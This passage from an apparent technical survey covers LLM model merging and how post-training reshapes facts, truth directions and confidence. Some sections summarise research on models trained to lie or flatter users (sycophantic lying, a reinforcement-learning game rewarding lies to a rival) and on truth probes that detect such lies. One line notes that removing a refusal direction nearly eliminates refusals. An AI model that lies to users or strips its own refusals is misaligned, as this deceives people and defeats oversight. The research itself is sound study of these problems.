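If averaging helps by strengthening what many updates share and weakening what is peculiar to each, adjusting a single update may have a similar effect. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose MonoSoup to do this. For each weight matrix, it uses singular value decomposition to divide the fine-tuning update into a strong and a weak group of directions, then multiplies the weak group by λ and the strong group by 1 − λ. It sets λ using only the update, and λ is higher when more of the update lies in weak directions.

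Both multipliers are at most 1, so MonoSoup also moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. Wise-FT, a simpler method, does only this. It takes a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The table compares the two methods on four of the 70 CLIP models. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on the five less familiar test sets.

| Fine-tuned model | Before | Wise-FT | MonoSoup |
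|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4% / 48.0% | 78.7% / 49.1% | 80.0% / 50.0% |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0% / 38.6% | 78.0% / 45.8% | 77.8% / 46.5% |
| Best on less familiar images | 78.1% / 50.7% | 78.1% / 51.5% | 78.3% / 51.6% |
| Worst on less familiar images | 76.5% / 36.7% | 77.1% / 45.2% | 78.6% / 44.2% |

A uniform soup of all 70 models scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.4% on less familiar images. On the less familiar images, it beat the model with the best ImageNet score by 3.4 points. Applying MonoSoup to that one model recovered 2.0 of those points and matched the soup on ImageNet. Wise-FT achieved much of the same improvement, although the researchers chose its mixing weight using its results on the less familiar images, which favours it. Much of a soup's benefit may therefore come from undoing part of the fine-tuning rather than from combining what different models learned.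 This applies to soups made for a single task, but not to task arithmetic, which combines abilities from several models that one model could not supply.

The hidden vectors changed in the same direction, but only slightly. For the model that did worst on less familiar images, last-layer CKA with the pretrained model was 0.67 on one set of such images, and MonoSoup raised it to 0.71. Keeping only the strong directions left it near 0.67, so those directions accounted for most of the drift from the pretrained representation. Deleting the weak directions entirely made the ImageNet models less accurate on both kinds of test, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's squared size.

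The gains in language models were smaller. On maths and science questions, MonoSoup usually improved fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B by two points or less. In a separate test, fine-tuning the same base model on English maths problems lowered its average score on maths problems in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. MonoSoup helped less after LoRA training, where the update has few weak directions to adjust.

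## Where merged models lose their parents' representations

A merged model's hidden vectors can differ from a parent's by enough to ruin its performance on that parent's task.

### Measuring and correcting the difference

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, measured this representation bias. For one parent and its task, they define it as

bias = (1 / Nm) × Σ |z(merged) − z(parent)|,

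where the sum runs over N test inputs and the m coordinates of each vector. A bias of 0.2 means that matching coordinates differ by 0.2 on average. Unlike CKA, this measure counts rotations, common shifts and changes of scale. That suits the purpose, because the merged model passes its vectors to the same classifier as the parent, and the classifier expects the parent's coordinates.

The merged models combined eight versions of a CLIP image model, each fine-tuned on a different task, such as recognising traffic signs or types of land in satellite images. In the last layer, bias was highest with plain averaging, lower with task arithmetic and lowest with AdaMerging, which learns how much of each update to use in each layer. Average accuracy rose in the same order, from 65.8% to 69.1% to 80.1%.

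Yang and colleagues conclude that representation bias is a major cause of merged models' poor performance. This is nearly true by definition, because they measured the vectors just before the classifier, and if those vectors matched the parent's exactly, the answers would match too. The measure therefore shows that something went wrong before the classifier, but doesn't identify the cause.

Their correction, called Surgery, subtracts an estimate of the bias from each last-layer vector z:

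z′ = z − W₂ ReLU(W₁z).

W₁ reduces the vector's 512 coordinates to 16 numbers, and W₂ expands them back to 512. Each task has its own W₁ and W₂, trained on unlabelled test images to bring the merged model's vectors close to the parent's. On one set of satellite images, this reduced the bias of task arithmetic from 0.30 to 0.13.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *SurgeryV2* that a larger correction module helped only up to a point. With task arithmetic, making the module 20 times larger raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 85.8%, but making it 100 times larger brought no substantial further gain. They also found that the bias grew steadily with depth, because each layer worked on vectors that earlier layers had already distorted. SurgeryV2 therefore adds a small correction after every layer.

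| Merging rule | No correction | Surgery, small module | Surgery, as many parameters as V2 | SurgeryV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.8% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1% | 80.9% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| TIES | 72.9% | 83.1% | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| AdaMerging | 80.1% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 89.3% |

The separate parents averaged 90.5% on their own tasks, and one model trained on all eight tasks scored 88.9%. In the model merged by task arithmetic, Surgery reduced the last layer's representation bias from 0.22 to 0.12, and SurgeryV2 reduced it to 0.06.

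The Surgery results also show that merging made some information unusable to the classifier without destroying it. The correction takes only the merged model's last-layer vector as input, so any distinction between images that it restores must still have been in that vector. However, the correction modules were trained and tested on the same images, although without labels.

SurgeryV2's results are weaker evidence of what survived merging. The method adds trained parts throughout the network, separately for each task, and training these parts can restore what the merged model lost. Both methods also need each image to be labeled by task, and they need the parent models during training.

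### Bias in models that write text

In a language model, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so errors could build up along the text. *DARTS* (Sharma, Padala and Subramanian, 2026) tested this on merges of three Llama-2-7B models specialised in code, maths and following instructions. For all three parents, the bias in the last layer was often two to three times as large at later tokens as at early ones.

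Sharma and colleagues attribute the increase to accumulating errors. The parents themselves may instead differ more at later positions, because a specialised model has more relevant context once it has processed most of a maths problem. Comparing each parent with the base model at every position would help separate the two explanations.

DARTS adapts Surgery by subtracting an extra vector learned for each position and by giving more weight in training to positions where the parent's next-token prediction is uncertain, since a small error there is more likely to change the output. On tests of code, maths and instruction-following, models merged with task arithmetic averaged 42.3% with DARTS, 37.6% with the original Surgery and 38.2% with no correction.

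That comparison used Surgery's worst result among six random orderings of the training examples. Averaged over all six orderings, DARTS scored 42.6% and Surgery 40.6%. Most of DARTS's gain came from weighting the uncertain positions. The position vectors added 0.9 points with this weighting and 0.1 without it, so the growth of bias along the text made little practical difference.

The maths results also show that representation bias, which measures how much a merged model differs from a parent, is not always harmful. The maths parent solved 39.7% of GSM8K problems, while one merged model, made with a larger share of each update, solved 46.2%. Correcting the merged model's vectors towards the parent's reduced the bias by 14% but lowered the score to 42.9%.

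### Variance collapse

Averaging can also make a signal weaker. Suppose that one hidden unit in each of two models varies from input to input with variance 1, and that the two units have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

¼(1 + 1 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2.

If the two units vary independently, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 1/2. With eight independent units, it falls to 1/8. This loss, called variance collapse, makes different inputs harder to tell apart. It can worsen with depth if each layer further weakens the signal it receives.

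*One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) cites a related finding by Qu and Horváth (2025). In merged networks, the part of a vector that depends on the input can shrink through the layers until the part shared by all inputs dominates. Rescaling the vectors can restore their length, but not the balance between the two parts.

Collapse this severe is mainly a danger for separately trained networks. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point still share most of their signal, so ρ is usually high. At ρ = 0.9, averaging two of them leaves 95% of the variance.

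The part that fine-tuning added is less protected. Write a parent's hidden vector as s + uᵢ, where s is the starting model's vector and uᵢ is the change made by fine-tuning parent i. If features combine roughly linearly, as they often do after fine-tuning from a common start, a merge that applies a share λ of every update differs from parent 1 by

−(1 − λ)u₁ + λ(u₂ + u₃ + … + uₖ).

The first term is dilution, the loss of part of what parent 1 learned, and the second is interference from the other parents. Plain averaging of eight models sets λ to 1/8, so the merged model keeps only an eighth of each parent's change, even though the total variance may hardly fall. A larger λ reduces dilution but increases interference. Task arithmetic can use a larger λ than averaging, and it had lower bias in the image models, which suggests dilution was the bigger problem there.

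### Where the parents diverge

Merging is riskier in layers where fine-tuning has made the parents' representations less similar. In *RECALL*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA on five tasks, including sentiment, medical questions and English-to-French translation. Given the same inputs, the resulting models had similar representations in the lower layers and increasingly different ones in the deeper layers. Models trained on related tasks stayed more alike. The paper shows these results only as curves, without listing the values.

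RECALL uses the pattern to choose a separate set of merging weights for each layer. It compares every model with a reference model by

S = exp(−‖r − r′‖² / 2),

where r and r′ are the two models' vectors for the same text, and averages S over a small set of typical examples. Each model's share of the merged layer is proportional to exp(S). With five models, all get 20% in a layer where their vectors are identical. Where the others look nothing like the reference, it gets about 40% and each of the others about 15%.

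The merged model averaged 62.8% over the five tasks, compared with 59.8% for plain averaging and 71.6% for the five specialists on their own tasks. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than weighting by similarity itself. When Wang and colleagues used CKA or cosine similarity instead, the merged model scored 57.5%, worse than plain averaging.

Gain and colleagues studied a case where the divergence does much more harm. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately for translation between English and four Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu), using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per direction. They later repeated the test with translation from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian. The table gives average BLEU scores, which rate a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

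| Translation | Starting model | Specialists, each on its own language | Best merge of the four specialists | One model trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| English into Indian languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| English into German, French, Arabic, Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 |

Merging kept about two thirds of the specialists' score when all of them wrote English, but only a fifth when each wrote a different Indian language. Lack of capacity cannot explain the failure, since a single model trained on all four Indian languages did three times as well as the best merge. Merging failed less badly for the last group of languages, which the starting model already translated fairly well, but the best merge still kept only about a quarter of what fine-tuning had added.

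To find the cause, they first checked whether the specialists used different MLP neurons. They recorded how often each neuron was active and compared these rates between specialists. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine similarity was usually above 0.98. Because activation rates are never negative, even two lists of random rates between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Still, there was no sign that each language had its own set of neurons.

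The specialists' vectors were less similar at the translated words than at the words of the English source text, where CKA stayed above 0.95. At the translated words, specialists that wrote English had an average CKA of 0.78 to 0.89 with the other specialists in the last layer. For those that wrote Indian languages, the average was 0.10 to 0.25, down from 0.69 to 0.89 one layer earlier. The specialists therefore still processed the English source text in much the same way, but prepared their output in incompatible ways.

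This low similarity brings the last layer closer to the independent signals in the variance calculation, even though the models share a starting point. But the low similarity may be more a result of the conflict than its cause. The last layer's vectors directly determine the next token, so models that write different languages have to differ there.

Gain and colleagues tested the last layers' role by replacing them in the merged model with those of the specialist for the language it was asked to write:

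| Layers taken from the specialist | Average BLEU, English into Indian languages |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Last layer | 4.2 |
| Last five layers | 7.2 |
| Five random layers, excluding the last five | 4.2 |
| All layers | 18.2 |

The last five layers recover more of the loss than five others do, but still only a quarter of it. The last layer alone, where similarity collapsed, recovers about 4%. Most of the damage therefore depends on changes in earlier layers, which fits Zhou's finding that tuned late layers often rely on tuned early ones.

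A simpler explanation may account for much of the result. Each specialist seems to have learned to write in its own language, whichever language the prompt asks for. The Hindi specialist, for example, scored 29.2 on Hindi but 0.3 on Bengali, below the starting model's 1.8. The four updates push the merged model towards four different languages when it translates from English, but all push it towards English when it translates into English.

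The same problem occurred with LoRA. Separate LoRA specialists scored 18.0 on average when translating from English into the Indian languages, about as well as the fully fine-tuned specialists, but merging the LoRA specialists gave scores below 0.1. Keeping the adapters separate and loading the right one for each language preserves their performance, but doesn't produce a single merged model.

### Predicting which merges collapse

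Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, looked for a measurement that predicts such failures. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and T5 models on eight language tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, and merged the eight versions of each model using five merging rules. They also merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRA models based on Mistral-7B. In two thirds of these groups, merging lowered the score on at least one task by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the parents' scores on every task.

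The tasks that failed were largely the same for all the merging rules tested. With Qwen2.5-3B, plain averaging lowered the sentiment score by 2% and the score on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, by 48%. Differences between tasks were statistically significant (p around 10⁻³⁶), but differences between merging rules were not (p = 0.58).

They then merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models and compared two kinds of predictor. One was the distance between the parents' last-layer vectors on 40 shared inputs. The other was a set of four measures of conflict between their weight updates, such as how often two updates had opposite signs. Cao and colleagues report only p-values, but with 28 pairs these imply the following correlations with the loss from merging, ignoring their signs:

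| Predictor | Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden vectors | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Four measures of weight conflict | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Hidden vectors were clearly the better predictor, but they explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation. The weight measures did poorly, though 28 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in seven of them. Weight measures have worked in image models, however, where Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that a small distance between task vectors consistently predicted better merging.

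For merges of eight models, a task's loss correlates more strongly with how much its model differed from the others, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 inferred from the p-values. But each group has only eight tasks, so a single failure can produce most of the correlation. Leaving out the worst task changes the correlation from 0.76 to about −0.2 in one LoRA group, but it stays high in the GLUE group.

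Cao and colleagues also used the measure to choose which models to merge. Replacing the most incompatible model in one group reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18–19%. That model's task was also the one that had collapsed, so replacing it with almost any other model might have helped. They report no random replacements for comparison.

### Whether the bound explains the collapse

Cao and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about distances. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two parents' hidden vectors, as a root mean square over inputs. For a merged model, take the mean squared distance to each parent, and let D be the largest of these. Then the smallest D that any merge can achieve lies between two limits:

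¼Δ² ≤ smallest D ≤ [d / (2(d + 1))] Δ²,

where d is the number of dimensions.

If two parents are a distance Δ apart, no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both, so the lower limit on the squared distance is ¼Δ². The midpoint between two parents reaches this limit. For three parents at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length Δ, the point equally far from all three has a squared distance of ⅓Δ² from each, which is the upper limit for d = 2. In a language model, d is in the thousands and the upper limit is close to ½Δ².

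The proof shows that, under its assumptions, some merge does at least as well as the upper limit. Only ¼Δ² is a bound that no merge can beat, although the study's introduction describes the upper limit that way.

Even the correct floor does not explain why models collapse. It limits how close the merged vectors can be to the parents' vectors, but not how accurate the merged model can be, because two parents can be far apart in directions that do not affect their answers. It also cannot predict which parent's task will suffer, because the distance between two parents is symmetric.

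The theorem behind the upper limit also assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss, which rules out the collapsed merges that the limit is supposed to explain. The proof then treats hidden vectors as linear in the weights, which a low loss along the path between two models does not guarantee. The correlation between distance and failure is useful evidence, but it does not depend on the theorem.

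Some of the failures may have occurred because merging disrupted how the models answer, not because information was lost. After merging with DARE, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% on two tasks that each have two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. It was probably writing something other than the allowed answers. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, all five merged versions of this model scored 63.2%, as if each gave the same answer every time.

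### Merging publicly available models

People who merge models often start from whatever models others have published, and the purposes of those models may overlap or conflict. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this practice on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of them with six methods, and evaluated the merged models on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

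Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their starting model, and on average they scored 1.1 points lower. Merging with task arithmetic reversed this loss:

| Versions merged | Merges that beat the starting model | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.5 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.7 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.0 |

The more elaborate methods did not do better. TIES and Model Stock stayed within a few tenths of a point of the starting model on average. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rebuild the merged update from its main directions, got worse as they combined more versions. With 12 versions, they scored 2.4 and 5.4 points below the starting model. They also moved the weights much further from the starting model than the other methods did.

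Hitit and colleagues also claim that task arithmetic usually beats the best of the versions it combines, but their figures for this comparison are inconsistent. For Qwen3-4B, they list 75% of the individual versions as scoring higher than the best one, which is impossible. Their comparison with the starting model does not have this problem.

These results are consistent with the collapses in translation and on GLUE. The 16 tests mostly measure general abilities that the starting model already had, so a merge can do well on them by staying close to that model. Averaging would reduce any harm that fine-tuning had done to those abilities in each version. It could also weaken each version's own speciality without lowering the average score. Hitit and colleagues did not examine hidden vectors, so their results cannot show how much of each parent's representation remained.

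## What happens to facts, truth and confidence

A test of knowledge combines three things that training could change separately, which together make up the model's epistemic content. The first is the fact itself, such as which country Milan is in. The second is an internal signal the model may have that separates true statements from false ones, whether or not its answer is truthful. The third is its confidence, the probability it assigns to each possible answer. If later training is only a wrapper over what pretraining built, all three should survive largely intact.

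Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) examined how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 represent facts, truth and confidence. They compared each base model with a version trained only by SFT and with the developer's instruct version, which had gone through every stage of post-training.

### Where the answer to a factual question depends on

To find where a model uses a fact, Du and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The prompt gives four example statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new statement for the model to label. For one pair of statements, the method has three steps:

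1. Run the model on the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and save the hidden vector at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden vector with the saved vector from the same layer and token.

After each replacement, they recorded log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. If a replacement raises the probability of "TRUE" from 10% to 90%, this score rises from −2.2 to 2.2, so the replaced vector carried information that determines the answer. Averaging the scores over many pairs shows which layers and tokens affect the answer.

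In every model, the important tokens were the city, the country and the last token. Across seven datasets, the maps of the Llama base model correlated with those of its SFT and instruct versions at 0.979 to 0.998. For Mistral, the correlations were above 0.96 with one exception. In that case, the SFT model leaned towards "TRUE" even for false statements, and the method could not work.

These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues first set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so many cells agree automatically. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sentences are also identical up to the city's name, so replacing a vector at an earlier word can't change the answer in any model. Replacing an early-layer vector at the city's name largely turns "Seattle" back into "Paris". The maps show where information about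 the city affects the answer, but they don't show which weights store the fact.

Du and colleagues also moved vectors between models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model's later layers can therefore still use the base model's encoding of a fact, while the tuned model's own vectors contain something the base model's later layers can't use. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops new ones.

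The failures might instead occur because a whole hidden vector also contains information about style and format, which could disturb the base model even if the fact itself is encoded as before. When Prakash and colleagues copied only the outputs of selected attention heads from a fine-tuned model into its base model, the transfer worked.

### The truth direction before and after training

To find the signal for truth, Du and colleagues averaged the hidden vectors of true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

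t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements).

Truth directions computed from the vectors at the last token, in layer 12 of Llama and layer 13 of Mistral, had high cosine similarity between the base, SFT and instruct models.

They then tested whether the base model's direction works in the tuned models, first as a probe and then for steering. Steering adds or subtracts t during a run to flip the answer, and its score is the share of the largest possible shift it achieves. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each direction taken from the five topics other than the one being tested.

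| Statements about | Probe accuracy: own direction | Base direction | Steering: own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
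| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction did about as well as the instruct model's own, and the SFT version and Mistral gave similar results. The steering results matter most because they show that the base model's direction still affects the tuned model's answers. The refusal direction changed much more. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the instruct model hardly reduced its refusals of harmful requests, while removing the instruct model's own direction nearly eliminated them.

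The signal for other kinds of falsehood may be less stable. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on "sycophantic lying", in which a model changes its answer to a science or maths question to match the belief of a user who claims expertise. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

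Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That explanation is speculative, since they did not test whether undoing the shift makes a model less sycophantic. The shift itself is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who compared the same simple facts across models, while Ying and colleagues compared different kinds of truth within each model. The truth signal was also not lost, because a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

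### What a failed probe shows

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can stop working after model training because of the data used to train the probe, rather than because the model has lost or hidden the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret bit (0 or 1), and reinforcement learning rewards the model for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival on every test trial.

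A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same vectors. The true bit always matches the rewarded answer in conversations with allies, so the first probe could have learned to read either. The two are opposites in conversations with rivals, so a probe that reads the rewarded answer gets almost every case backwards.

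The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but too little data would not normally push a score so far below chance. More seriously, the bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than the model's own knowledge. The result still shows that a score below 0.5 is not evidence of lost information.

Retraining the probe for each condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B different instructions and compared a retrained probe with one kept fixed. Under one set of instructions, both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, however, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

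A probe can also improve after fine-tuning because it detects traces of the fine-tuning itself rather than the property it is meant to measure. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that honest and dishonest conditions became easier to tell apart after fine-tuning. In five models, the best AUROC was between 0.725 and 0.838 before fine-tuning and rose by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper acknowledges that its probes may be detecting such traces. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies facts implanted by fine-tuning, controls for this problem by implanting both true and false facts and including both in the probe's training data, so that signs of artificial training text are not enough to identify the false ones.

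### Whether cities and countries can stand for harder questions

Du and colleagues mostly used short, undisputed statements. They checked that their findings on where facts matter also hold for facts taken from the SFT training data, but these are just as simple ("The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris"). Other studies give reasons to doubt that the results extend to complex, obscure or contested knowledge.

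In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other tuned models. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" labelled almost all negated statements incorrectly, calling true ones false and false ones true. It had learned something that depends on whether a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

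Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from layer 12, where this change was only half complete. At that layer, a direction that reverses for negated statements and one that does not each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. All six topics in the transfer table use mainly affirmative statements, so the stable direction that Du and colleagues found may be partly one that works only for affirmative statements.

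Probes failed more badly on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the truth of the longer statements was decodable, but along a different direction. For simple facts, when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the truth direction was nearly at right angles to the one found without that question. These results show that truth directions are specific to a task, but not how training changes them, because the study did not compare base and tuned models.

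Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements were true, then asked again after showing them 100 statements about invented places, medicines or words. The typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. When the 100 statements were about well-known fictional places instead, that share was 27%.

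The statements that models stopped affirming often involved rare concepts, technical terms or ambiguous names. In six models, they included statements about places with an unclear political status, such as villages in Guam, so even city-and-country statements are not all equally stable. Dies and colleagues also retrained truth probes with the invented statements labelled as true, and fewer than 2% of the true city statements changed classification. This test never put the invented statements in the prompt, so it does not show that the internal signal stayed steady while the answers changed.

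Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims and changing facts to later work, so the evidence for a stable truth direction covers only settled facts. Extending it to claims that people or cultures disagree about would be a guess.

### Confidence after post-training

Confidence changes much more than the truth direction for simple facts. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply, for example 70% of the time when it gives them a probability of 70%. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups b by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

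ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in a group and N the total. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base and instruct models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Four of their seven pairs show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
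| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

If the 12B instruct model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence must be about 93% (0.40 + 0.53), though only 40% of its answers are right. On GPQA, another hard test, average confidence rose from around 40% in the base models to over 90% in the instruct models.

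Du and colleagues tested whether the change in confidence comes from **entropy neurons**, neurons in the last layer that make the output probabilities more or less even while hardly changing which token ranks first. They picked the ten clearest examples in each model. In each of the five model pairs, eight to ten of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, and their weights were nearly identical. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change.

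That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they compared the neurons' weights and not their activity. Entropy neurons could become more or less active while their weights stay the same, as the toxic neurons did in Lee and colleagues' work. The result does show that post-training did not replace the entropy neurons with others.

The training objective offers a more direct explanation. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of the questions that a model can't tell apart. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. In reinforcement learning, the average reward for right answers is highest when the model always chooses A, so its confidence rises to 100% while A is still right only 70% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this account with experiments on Qwen3-4B. On the same data, SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO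 made calibration worse. The DPO result may not apply to training on ordinary human preferences, because the rejected responses were random wrong labels or, for maths and trivia questions, empty strings.

Some of the overconfidence depends on how a conversation presents an answer. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer shown as their own than in the same answer shown as a user's, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this effect to reduce overconfidence without retraining. If changing the presentation can improve calibration, the model must still have some information about its uncertainty. Earlier work that the paper reviews found that models are also overconfident when they state their confidence in words, so asking them is not a reliable way to get this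 information.

High confidence also doesn't make an answer stable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that post-training widened the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives. But when a user challenged the answer without giving a reason, post-trained models gave it up more often than their base models did, at every level of certainty. Base models mostly kept their answers, except on one set of two-option questions. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the formats of the base and tuned models, so the chat format was not the cause.

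### Teaching new facts can damage old ones

Post-training data often contain facts that the model doesn't know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested what happens to existing knowledge when a model learns them. They sorted questions by whether a model always or never answered them correctly, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A separate set of known facts, left out of training, showed what the model forgot. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

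| Weights trained | New facts learned | Left-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning alone did little harm. Accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93% before falling by about 15 points, and it fell only as the model learned the new facts. Training only the attention weights avoided this drop because the model learned almost no new facts.

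Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss while still teaching the new facts. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised later departures from that copy's output probabilities. Accuracy then fell by only about 2 points. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that shifts in output predict forgetting better than shifts in weights.

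The damage was smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. Training on 15,000 examples from a public instruction dataset left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

One experiment tested why learning new facts makes models less accurate on old ones by teaching them that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. A lack of room for new facts can't explain this difference, since the model learned both sets completely.

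They then mixed pieces of code into the realistic names. The more a name's vector resembled those of real cities in the base model, the more the model forgot:

| Type of name (10,000 new facts) | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
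| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, and learning that a new place is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for an old place by roughly

η × c × (k_new · k_old),

where η is the learning rate and c depends on the answers involved. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. With many new facts, these pushes add up, and the model predicts that forgetting grows with the number of facts times their average squared similarity to the old one.

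This predicts the order in the table, but with the similarities listed there, it doesn't fit the effect of scale. For a million random codes, the product is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, it is about 5,000. The codes should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused less. One possible reason is that all the vectors share a large common component, which raises every cosine similarity without making the places interfere. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

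The vectors of real places also moved at layer 14. Their average cosine similarity to the original vectors fell to about 0.95 with random codes and about 0.89 with realistic names. If their lengths stayed the same, the vectors moved by about 32% and 47% of their length. The first shift appeared as the model learned the answer format, and it did little harm to the facts. Vectors can therefore move far while the knowledge stays intact, and whether the movement comes from interference between similar items matters more than its size.

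Kaplan and colleagues note that training may have damaged only the model's ability to recall a fact, while the fact is still stored. Testing how quickly the model relearns the fact, as Jain and colleagues did with counting, could help show whether it is.

### Truth and confidence in merged models

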